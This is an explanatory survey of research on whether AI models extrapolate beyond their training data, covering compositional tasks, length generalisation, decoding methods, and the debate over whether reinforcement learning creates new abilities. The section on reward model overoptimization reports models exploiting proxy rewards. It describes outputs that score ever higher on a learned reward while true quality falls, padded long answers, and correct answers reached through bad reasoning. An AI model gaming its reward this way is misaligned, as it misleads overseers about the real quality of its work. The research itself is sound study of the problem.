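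Scores depended heavily on how varied the training data was. Models trained on 30, 42, 56 and 90 pairs, none with *a* = 5, scored 0.3%, 15.8%, 56.9% and 82.5% respectively. The smaller sets also left out the higher values of *b*, so part of the rise comes from wider coverage. But the missing values can't explain the 0.3% score, because the smallest set included every value of *b* from 0 to 5, and about six in ten test problems use those values.

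Earlier work on linear functions also gave mixed results. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* reported in 2022 that a transformer's error rose only gently on unfamiliar kinds of prompt and stayed close to that of least squares, the standard method of fitting a line. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024), Naim, Fouilhé and Asher found that their small transformers had "boundary values" beyond which they stopped generalising. Training on a wider range of numbers moved the boundaries outwards but made the models less precise.

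### Reasoning step by step

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues tested how well this carries over to new cases, using strings of letters and two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string and then the final one. The group trained its models from scratch, at sizes from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters.

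The models wrote the whole chain correctly every time when tested on combinations of operations that appeared in training. When training covered three of the four possible combinations and the test used the fourth, they wrote 0.01% of the chains correctly. They got none right when the test used an operation that had never appeared in training.

When the training data left out two position shifts in a row, the model always got the intermediate string right but almost always got the final one wrong. In that data, a position shift in first place was always followed by an alphabet shift, so a model could fit those examples without using the second instruction. The examples fit both this shortcut and the intended rule, just as Goodman's emeralds fit both "green" and "grue". In another test, the model had seen the two operations in only one order and had to apply them in the other. It always wrote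 the wrong intermediate string but reached the right answer, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result.

The models quickly learned to handle the missing combination in a further round of training, where it made up only about 0.015% of the data. This suggests that they already had the parts and lacked only evidence about how to put them together.

Zhao and colleagues also varied length and format. Models trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to produce four. Models also failed when a task took a number of steps they had not seen in training. Random changes to the prompt also hurt performance, and inserting an extra token hurt it most.

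The paper supports its explanation with a theorem. Let B be the largest possible loss (the penalty for a wrong answer) and Δ the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. With high probability, the average test loss is at most the training loss plus 2BΔ, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. But when the test contains only combinations that never occur in training, Δ equals 1, so the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. The theorem is therefore compatible with any result, including a perfect score, on the combinations where the models failed.

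### Harder problems, combined skills and new strategies

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) moved closer to realistic use by testing two pretrained models of 7 billion parameters on competition-style mathematics. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct; Qwen2.5-Math-7B followed the same patterns. The benchmark generates problems from 40 templates and computes the answers by program. It separates three kinds of departure from the training problems, adapted from Margaret Boden's work on creativity. The first is a harder instance of a familiar problem, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after learning to count them in an octagon. The second is a combination of skills, such as finding the common divisor of two polynomials after learning to find common divisors of integers and roots of polynomials. The third requires a new strategy. For example, a model might learn to count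 arrangements case by case and then meet a problem where that takes far too long, and the practical way is to count everything and subtract the excess.

For each kind, the group applied reinforcement learning with 1,000 problems and compared scores before and after. Scores improved the most on harder instances, though unevenly. On logic puzzles, training on the two easiest levels raised accuracy by 61 percentage points at those levels and by 53 points at the next level. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. On problems asking for the greatest common divisor of two integers, accuracy at the fifth level stayed at 3% even after training on the first four.

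Training raised accuracy on one geometry skill by nearly 70 points, from 13%, but problems that needed two separately trained skills usually gained only a few points. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing either skill with a closely related one reduced the gain.

Training hardly improved accuracy on problems that tested for new strategies, and accuracy stayed near zero on most of them. The one clear gain, of 10 points, came from variants that the familiar method could still solve. On one set of problems about the rank of a matrix, accuracy fell from 70% to 40%, apparently because training had strengthened the model's tendency to use the familiar method.

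That 70% also shows the limits of the design. The researchers controlled the 1,000 extra problems but not the pretraining, so a "new" strategy was new only to the last stage of training. They also trained only two small models, both from the same family.

### Problems longer than any in training

The most striking successes involve problems longer than those in training. In *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), small learned controllers trained to add numbers of up to three digits could also add 5,000-digit numbers. Others, trained to multiply numbers of up to five digits, could multiply 1,000-digit numbers. These were the longest numbers the researchers tested. The binary versions needed at most a few hundred training items and then ran correctly for tens of millions of steps. However, these controllers are not language models, and only some training runs succeeded. According to the paper,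 the controllers could have fit the training data without learning a rule that keeps working on longer numbers, so the method's inductive bias must have favoured such a rule.

*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) trained a machine with a separate memory on inputs of up to 40 symbols. Of the 30 runs that fitted the training data, 27 kept their accuracy on inputs of up to 500 symbols. A transformer trained on the same data reversed strings of 40 symbols without error but did no better than chance at 50.

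A standard transformer applies a fixed number of layers, however long the problem is. *PAR* (2026) instead runs the same layers repeatedly and trains each pass to complete one more stage of the task. The model had to track the order of five objects through a series of swaps. After training on problems with at most 16 operations, it got the complete order right 95.5% of the time on problems 16 times as long. Ordinary Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters stayed near chance at that length.

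Writing out steps, known as chain-of-thought, lets a transformer do more computation, but the text grows longer than any in training. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that, under standard assumptions and with a fixed vocabulary, chain-of-thought does not widen the class of problems a transformer can learn to solve at every length. The obstacles are copying repeatedly and finding the latest occurrence of an item. Adding "signpost" tokens, whose number grows with the problem's size, removes the barrier in theory and helped in experiments.

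Another remedy is to summarise the reasoning regularly, so that the model never has to read much at once. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used this on Sudoku, where the total reasoning in the tests was orders of magnitude longer than in training. According to the paper, this is much simpler than ordinary length generalisation because each segment stays at a familiar length.

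More training of the same kind often does not help. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) cites growing evidence that larger models and more examples often make little difference to length generalisation, the ability to handle inputs longer than those in training. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) found that lengthening the training examples can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), performance on longer texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps under the usual settings, then fell. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, greatly reduced the problem.

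### Which departures are easiest

The studies measure distance from the training data differently, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Still, the easiest test was new behaviour that familiar structures could produce, on which Voigt and colleagues' models performed no worse. Longer problems were the next easiest, but only for systems whose design or training makes them repeat the same step. Results for new combinations range from almost complete failure to 82.5%, and new strategies were the hardest.

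Results on new combinations probably differ because some training sets were more varied than others. A model might fit three combinations of two operations with a shortcut instead of learning the rule, but 90 pairs of coefficients leave much less room for that. Varying something in training gives the model evidence about which rules still hold when it changes, even if the training data doesn't include the test case.

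### Do the results describe frontier models?

Some direct evidence suggests larger models fail in similar ways. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on their letter puzzles, the failures followed the same trends. Sun and colleagues tested four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on increasingly complex problems, and accuracy fell from nearly perfect towards zero. On a problem about distributing letters among containers, giving the models 32 attempts raised the success rate to nearly 100% at low complexity. At the sixth level it remained zero, although a standard algorithm would have had to track only 36 states.

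DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests that it made errors for reasons other than failing to learn the rule. In about 38% of its wrong responses at the lowest level of complexity, the model reached the right answer and then abandoned it. On harder matrix problems, it devoted less of its text to calculation and more to guesses, though the calculations it did make became more accurate. The models tested are well over a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

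Scale could help a frontier model in two ways. Voigt and colleagues argue that an internet-sized corpus contains something close to almost any benchmark problem, so a model may score well because the problems resemble its training data. But their results, like those of Shinto and colleagues, show that varied data also improve performance on cases missing from training. A high score on a public benchmark doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

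A blog post, *Pretraining, Post-training, and Test-Time Reasoning* (2025), argues that reasoning models only link short steps, each of which is interpolation, and that errors build up along the chain. With a 1% chance of error at each step, a chain of 100 steps does succeed only 37% of the time, but with a 0.01% chance it succeeds 99% of the time. A long series of familiar steps can also lead to a result that appears in no training text, just as a proof can reach a new result when every line follows an ordinary rule of logic. The post denies that this is "genuine" extrapolation, but that depends on the definition and doesn't limit what results a model can reach.

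### Context-directed extrapolation

In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) argue that text-only models extend patterns learned in training, which they call priors, and that the prompt selects which patterns to extend. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", the base version of Llama 3 70B answered 12, adding one to the sum as the two examples do. A base model needs such examples, while a model trained to follow instructions can work from a description of the task.

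Bonial and colleagues argue against two rival views, one of which is that language models are "stochastic parrots" that merely produce likely text. They point out that models can learn an invented phrase from one definition and interpret it in new sentences. They concede that their account of base models superficially resembles the parrot view.

The paper disputes the view that large models develop advanced general reasoning. It cites tests in which small changes to a familiar task, such as doing arithmetic in base 9, lowered accuracy. It also cites a test of spotting social blunders, on which the best models scored 0.4 and children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82. It concludes that models can understand a generalisation shown to them but cannot apply knowledge to new cases when nobody has supplied the generalisation.

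People who think models can reason have good replies. The best models in the social test belonged to the Flan-T5 family, which is several generations old. People also make more mistakes in base 9, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that a model lacks the general rule. AI proofs of long-open mathematical problems, which a later section covers, are hard to reconcile with an inability to apply knowledge to new cases. The paper excludes agents and models that use tools, so its claim wouldn't cover any proof that depended on feedback from a proof checker, but that exclusion also leaves out much of what frontier systems now do.

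Like Howard's account, this one is weak because almost any success can count as the extension of some prior. Bonial and colleagues say that it would count against their account if a model kept applying knowledge correctly after changes to the prompt that rule out help from training priors. But when the training data is secret, nobody can be sure that a change has ruled out such help. Their practical advice is more convincing. They recommend testing each problem alongside nearly identical versions that have different answers, and reporting how much the results vary with the wording.

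### Reliability on easy questions

Frontier models also make mistakes on simple tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores don't estimate everyday accuracy.

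The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Some drop is unavoidable, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time if its errors were independent. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

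The exam measures reliability on questions that were not chosen for their distance from the training data. This gives a baseline for judging extrapolation. If a model sometimes miscounts mugs, one failure on an unfamiliar problem is weak evidence that the unfamiliarity caused it. An experimenter needs repeated tries on both the unfamiliar problem and a familiar one of similar difficulty. A model that solves a new problem once in several attempts can solve it, but not reliably.

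### Training on text up to a past date

A test can combine a known boundary with a realistic task by training a model only on text written before some date and asking it for a later discovery. The experimenter knows the right answer, and the model can't have read it if the corpus contains no later text. The best-known version comes from Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. According to The News' *New AGI benchmark* (2026), he suggested training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would accept success as proof of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans. In February 2026, he thought existing tools did not yet generate hypotheses of that quality, according to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea*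 (2026).

The date is well chosen because much of the material already existed. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and, two years later, the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, so a model could have checked its answer against that shift. But nobody had yet treated gravity as the curvature of space and time, or found the equations that make this precise. In OMEGA's terms, the task requires both combining skills and finding a new strategy.

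A failure would be hard to interpret, because nearly every physicist of the time failed too. The model might also be weak, since far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model trains on. If the model succeeded, the experimenters might have helped it. A prompt that mentions curved space gives away the central idea, and someone who knows the answer could pick it out of thousands of wrong theories. A fair test would fix the prompt and the number of attempts in advance and have the model choose its own best answer.

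Researchers have begun to build language models with historical training cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, trained on text up to that year, and checks the cutoff with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. One check measures the probability the model assigns to a description of each event, and another tests whether it can recall the event. Correct recall of an event after 1913 suggests that later text has leaked into the corpus. According to the paper, a correct answer about an earlier event could also come from a modern account in the corpus.

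*Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese trained on text up to 1840. The researchers tested how well it predicted historical annals from before and after the cutoff, using a modern model as a reference. Relative to the modern model, its predictions were worse for the later years, as expected. But other models trained on older text showed a similar decline, including one whose training data included the test work, so this check could not isolate the effect of the cutoff. Both sets of checks test for information about the past. No model of this kind appears to have produced a major discovery from after its cutoff.

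A faster version of the test uses current models and scientific papers published after the models' training ended. *InquiTree* (2026) gave AI agents research problems drawn from 30 papers and found that they did worse on papers published after the agents' training cutoff. Some of the cutoff dates are estimates, and a recent paper may repeat ideas already in print. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked models to predict later results and found that skill at scientific reasoning did not guarantee good predictions. Some experimental results may not follow from anything already in print.

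## Pushing a model past the best examples it was trained on

People often want outputs better than any in the training data, such as a protein more stable than any known one. Several methods use what a model has learned about how good examples differ from poor ones, and try to go further in the same direction. But the training data don't show whether that trend continues past the best example, and each method works only as far as it does.

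### Asking for a higher score

The most direct method is to label every training example with its score, train a model to produce an example with a given score, then ask for a high score. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied this to video games and simulated robots in *Decision Transformer*. They wrote each recorded episode as a sequence that listed, for each step, the total reward still to come, the current state and the action taken. They trained a transformer to predict each action from everything before it in the sequence. To use the model, they supplied a starting state and a target total reward, subtracted each reward from the target as it arrived, and continued until the episode ended.

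In a small demonstration, the model trained only on random walks through a graph, yet it found the shortest paths when asked at each point for the highest possible return. On larger tasks, much of the benefit seems to come from picking out the good part of the data. Trained on data from controllers about a third as good as an expert, the model scored 42.6, 67.6 and 74.0 on three simulated running robots, where 100 is expert level. Imitating only the best tenth of the same data gave scores of 42.9, 65.9 and 78.8. But Chen and colleagues reported that the model could sometimes extrapolate. In the Atari game Seaquest, for example, they could set a target above the best recorded episode.

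According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally set a model's initial target return above the highest return theoretically possible, to nudge the model towards better actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that training does not constrain what a model does when the target is far above any return in the data.

The survey also describes a problem that arises when rewards depend on chance. Suppose one action always earns 5 points, and another earns 10 points a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. Every recorded episode with 10 points came from the gamble, so a model asked for 10 will gamble too, although that earns only 1 point on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such models may also struggle to combine good parts of different episodes. Older methods that estimate the value of each state can in principle do this.

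The same approach works on text when the requested quality is easy to define. *An Empirical Study of Extrapolation in Text Generation with Scalar Control* (2021) trained models to write sentences of a requested length, up to 20, and some followed requests for longer sentences almost perfectly. Sentiment control was less precise. A longer sentence only needs more words, but it is less clear what a review should contain to be more positive than any in the data.

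For proteins, making repeated small changes may be safer than making one large change. *Deep Extrapolation for Attribute-Enhanced Generation* (Chan, 2021) defined the task as producing samples that score higher than every training sample, and found that a few examples from beyond the training range improved the results. *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement* (2023) instead trained a model to make small improvements and applied it repeatedly. One test used a protein from AAV, a virus that gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells. The training data held no sequence better than the natural one, but the method produced a varied set of candidates that another model rated better. The result is only as good as that second model's predictions for unfamiliar proteins.

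### Subtracting a weaker model

Contrastive decoding extends the line from a weak language model through a strong one. If *s*ₛ and *s*𝓌 are the logarithms of the probabilities that the strong and weak models give a token, the combined score is

s = sₛ + β(sₛ − s𝓌).

At β = 0, this is the strong model alone. A larger β adds more of the difference between the strong and weak models, on the assumption that what improved from the weak model to the strong one should improve further.

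The table shows an invented example with three candidates for the next word after "The capital of Australia is". The strong model gives Sydney, which is wrong, a slightly higher probability than Canberra, and the gap is much larger in the weak model. At β = 1, the combined score corresponds to the strong probability squared, divided by the weak one. This gives 0.50²/0.80 = 0.31 for Sydney and 0.48²/0.199 = 1.16 for Canberra. Dividing each number by the total for all three candidates converts them to probabilities.

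| Next word | Strong model | Weak model | β = 1 with cut-off | β = 1 without | β = 2 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 50% | 80% | 21% | 17% | 2% |
| Canberra | 48% | 19.9% | 79% | 62% | 25% |
| custard | 2% | 0.1% | 0% | 21% | 73% |

"Custard" is a poor answer, but the strong model gives it 20 times the probability that the weak model does, so a large enough β ranks it first. To prevent this, the method discards any token whose probability under the strong model is less than a fraction α of the top token's. With α = 0.1, a word needs a probability of at least 5% here, which rules out "custard". *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) describes the original version, in which the software picks the surviving token with the largest difference. The weighted version in the table follows *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language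 Models* (2023), and *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) still uses it.

The weak model has to make the same kinds of mistakes as the strong one, but more often. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) recommends using the smallest model from the same family, such as one with 125 million parameters for a strong model with 13 billion. Using a much cruder weak model, based on counts of short word sequences, made the text worse because that model made too many errors of its own.

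### Guidance in image models

Image generators use nearly the same arithmetic. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. In classifier-free guidance, the model predicts the finished picture twice at each step, once without the prompt (*u*) and once with it (*c*). The software then uses u + w(c − u) as the prediction for that step. A weight *w* of 1 gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and a larger weight exaggerates whatever the prompt changed.

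Suppose brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the model predicts 0.4 for some pixel without the prompt and 0.5 with it. A guidance weight of 3 gives 0.7. A weight of 7.5, a common default in one popular generator, gives 1.15, which is brighter than any pixel in the training pictures. Moderate guidance makes pictures sharper and closer to the prompt, but less varied. Stronger guidance produces garish colours and harsh contrast, and eventually distorted shapes. Software can clip or rescale the out-of-range values, but the model still has to continue from a half-finished picture unlike those it trained on.

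### Outperforming the teachers without a new idea

A model trained only to imitate people can outperform all of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters on written records of chess games from the website Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next characters of a record, without being given the rules or a view of the board. The researchers trained three models, on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, and rated each model from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, where the software nearly always selects the most likely continuation, the first two models both reached about 1500, but the third did not exceed 1500.

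A low temperature improves play because it works like a majority vote. Suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among six poor moves. A model that imitates these players perfectly also finds the best move 40% of the time when sampled at temperature 1. But each poor move has a probability of only 10%, so always picking the most likely move gives the best one every time. Zhang and colleagues proved, for an idealised case in which all teachers contribute equally, that a perfect imitator at temperature 1 cannot beat the best teacher, because its average result is the average of theirs.

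In the experiment, the benefit came mostly from a small number of positions. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions.

Voting should also help when teachers have different specialities. If each is reliable on one subject and guesses at random on the rest, the wrong guesses are spread across different answers and the right answer gets the most votes. But if 60% of players make the same mistake, a model at low temperature will make it every time, which is worse than the players' average. Voting also can't find a move that hardly anyone would play.

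Shared errors may explain why the third model did not improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. In positions common enough to compare, players' moves varied less in the data sets with higher rating caps, though three data sets are too few to establish the cause. Zhang and colleagues also say that a model's success at cancelling errors is not evidence that it can devise solutions beyond a human expert. In follow-up work in 2025, several of them distinguished cancelling errors from relying on the right teacher for each question and from combining knowledge that is spread across teachers.

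### Where a proxy score stops tracking quality

To go beyond voting, developers often search for outputs that score highly on a reward model, which is trained to approximate people's preferences. Because the reward model was trained on ordinary answers, its scores can be badly wrong for the unusual ones that a search turns up. A harder search is more likely to find answers whose scores are too high.

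Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much true quality suffers when a model is optimised against an imperfect proxy for it. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's choices, optimised answers against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. In the simplest method, best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

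They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far this selection moves the output from the original model. For each answer, one takes the natural logarithm of its probability after selection divided by its probability before, then averages over the selected answers. For best-of-*n*, Gao and colleagues used the formula KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0 for one sample, 1.4 for 10 and about 10 for 60,000. They found that the true reward followed

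R(d) = d(α − βd), with d = √KL.

R is the average gold score, on a scale where the original model averages 0 and gold scores have a standard deviation of 1. The constant α is the rate at which true quality first improves with *d*, and β controls how fast that rate falls as *d* grows. Both constants depend on the proxy. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so true quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β).

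With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the true reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to a KL of 4 and about 147 samples. Ten samples already give 0.83. The reward falls to 0.95 with 1,000 samples and 0.66 with 60,000. At d = 4, or about 24 million samples, the selected answers are no better than the original model's average, even though their proxy scores are the highest yet.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a slightly different formula, R(d) = d(α − β ln d), fitted better. Larger proxies and more preference data both reduced the damage. Using a larger model to write the answers did not increase the damage, though the researchers compared only two sizes.

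Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall in true quality. If the proxy is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with equal variance, then an answer 2 points above average on the proxy is on average 1 point above average on the true score. The true gain is half the apparent gain, but it keeps growing as the proxy score rises. For true quality to fall, the relation between the proxy and the true score has to change outside the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy would keep rewarding length after extra words had stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen models produce very long answers where short ones were preferable.

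*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods too, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so the exact shape matters less than the existence of a peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Developers would need to know this relationship when deciding how much data to collect.

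A model can reach the right answer through bad steps, so even an exact check of the final answer is only a proxy for sound reasoning. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found that also rewarding correct intermediate steps reduced this exploitation of the reward and improved accuracy on complex problems.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

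Reinforcement learning with a verifier avoids most of the trouble with learned scores, but it can reinforce only what the model already produces. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same reward, and the usual methods give the model nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more likely to appear.

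Taken literally, the second view is nearly always true, because a language model gives some probability to every string. It is more useful to ask how many attempts the base model would need. The standard measure is pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

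Suppose a base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 3% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, for an average of 96%, while the trained model can't get above 50%. Training has made the model much better on a single attempt but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

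Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when given few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On a set of science and mathematics questions called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

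Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it could solve in one benchmark. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was valid, so the model was not just guessing. It also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model raised the score at every *k*, so the limit came from the training method, not the model's size. They concluded that the reinforcement learning of the time did not produce new ways of reasoning, but suggested that larger training runs or repeated interaction with an environment might.

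Some later studies support them. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found more questions with verified correct answers only before training than only after it. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the models' final output probabilities but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors.

### Replies from longer and better-aimed training

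One reply is that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. Training usually samples about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance that 256 attempts would all fail is (7/8)^256, or about one in 700 trillion. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that more training on that problem can't raise pass@256 but can still make the model's solutions less varied. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through the training problems instead of 5, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

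In the same runs, the trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. This is real but modest evidence of new ability. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems. The group's improved method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, a gain of 3 problems out of 30. On three larger benchmarks, the change was at most 0.4 points.

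Longer training on the right problems can have a much larger effect. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model on a family of programming problems that the base model never solved. It first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps. Then the model found the key strategy, and its pass@*k* eventually rose by nearly 100 percentage points. This is hard to describe as the model just using an existing strategy more often. The result also suggests that the training in OMEGA, which almost never produced new strategies, may have been too short or too poorly graded to find them. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) also started with problems the model never solved, and got past this by adding easier ones to the training set.

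Training for longer is not enough by itself. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that hard problems did the most to expand what a model could solve, but that prolonged training on them made it forget how to solve easier ones. They think this explains why earlier studies of prolonged training found gains on unfamiliar tasks, where a model has little to forget. In mathematics, losses on easy problems can hide the gains on hard ones.

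The clearest test also controlled the pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on arithmetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. On problems within the original range, pass@128 never improved. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both at that level and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. The model learned to solve longer problems than any in its training data, but only when the training problems were just beyond what it could reliably do.

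Results on combining skills are less consistent. In an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, described in Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), models that knew two functions separately learned through reinforcement learning to apply one to the output of the other. *Select and Improve* (2026) found no such improvement unless earlier training had included some combined problems. Qu's own experiments suggest why these results might differ. Models that had mastered every component still failed to improve if no complete solution appeared during training, but a small amount of training on combinations was enough for them to start improving. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. After training, the models solved puzzles with more numbers and with solution structures missing from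 training, an ability that pass@*k* alone would not reveal.

The evidence against the skeptics is stronger for agents, which act and receive feedback over many turns. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent's best result in two attempts was better than the base model's best in sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to settle the matter, since Yue and colleagues' base models often needed more than that to catch up. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, provided each attempt allowed enough turns.

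From identical starting points, the trained agents were no better at choosing individual steps. They chose the better action in 46.8% of cases on a programming task and 42.8% on a navigation game, but in about two-thirds of cases after an error. The base model assigned reasonable probabilities to most of the trained agent's actions individually, but a very low probability to the whole sequence. If a base model takes the right step half the time, it will complete 20 steps in a row about once in a million attempts. An agent that can reliably complete all 20 has gained a useful ability, even if none of its steps is new.

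Most of these results fit Qu's three cases. If the base model already finds complete solutions, reinforcement learning mainly makes them more frequent and can lose rare ones. If the model has the component skills but seldom combines them, training can produce solutions the base model would almost never find, as long as some attempts succeed or earn partial credit. If the model lacks the component skills, it usually needs new examples first. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 with guidance from a teacher on the hardest problems, but some of the new ability presumably came from the teacher.

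Reinforcement learning can therefore sometimes take a model beyond what its base model can do in practice. How often this happens in the largest models is still unknown, because most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and outsiders usually cannot sample from the base versions of the leading commercial models.

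## The argument that generated outputs are new or good but not both

Reinforcement learning differs from imitation because it scores the model's own attempts. In *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded talk posted on 31 May 2026, Richard Sutton argues that no machine can discover anything without some such evaluation. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, begins with an old joke about a reviewer who calls a piece of research novel and good, then adds that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. He thinks this describes almost all generative AI, including language models and image generators.

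### Sutton's argument

Sutton argues that no generated output is both good and new, because each is based either on training data or on randomness. A model trained on examples learns to produce output like them. When it follows its training data, the output is good because the data are good, but it adds nothing new. Novelty comes from the random choices the software makes at each step.

Sutton doesn't consider this a defect for most purposes. People want nothing new in a summary, and they call any additions hallucinations. They do want a bedtime story to be new, but they can't tell how new it is because the internet holds too many possible sources. But he calls the reviewer's verdict devastating for science and mathematics.

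Discovery, in his account, means trying varied things, evaluating them and keeping the ones that worked best. Evolution and the scientific method both work this way. Ordinary generative models supply variation but cannot evaluate their output as they run, so a valuable new idea would go unrecognised and be lost. A person can do the evaluating instead, and someone who generates a batch of pictures and keeps the best one has made a discovery with the model's help. To make discoveries without a person, a system needs a goal that it can check itself, such as checkmate or a completed proof.

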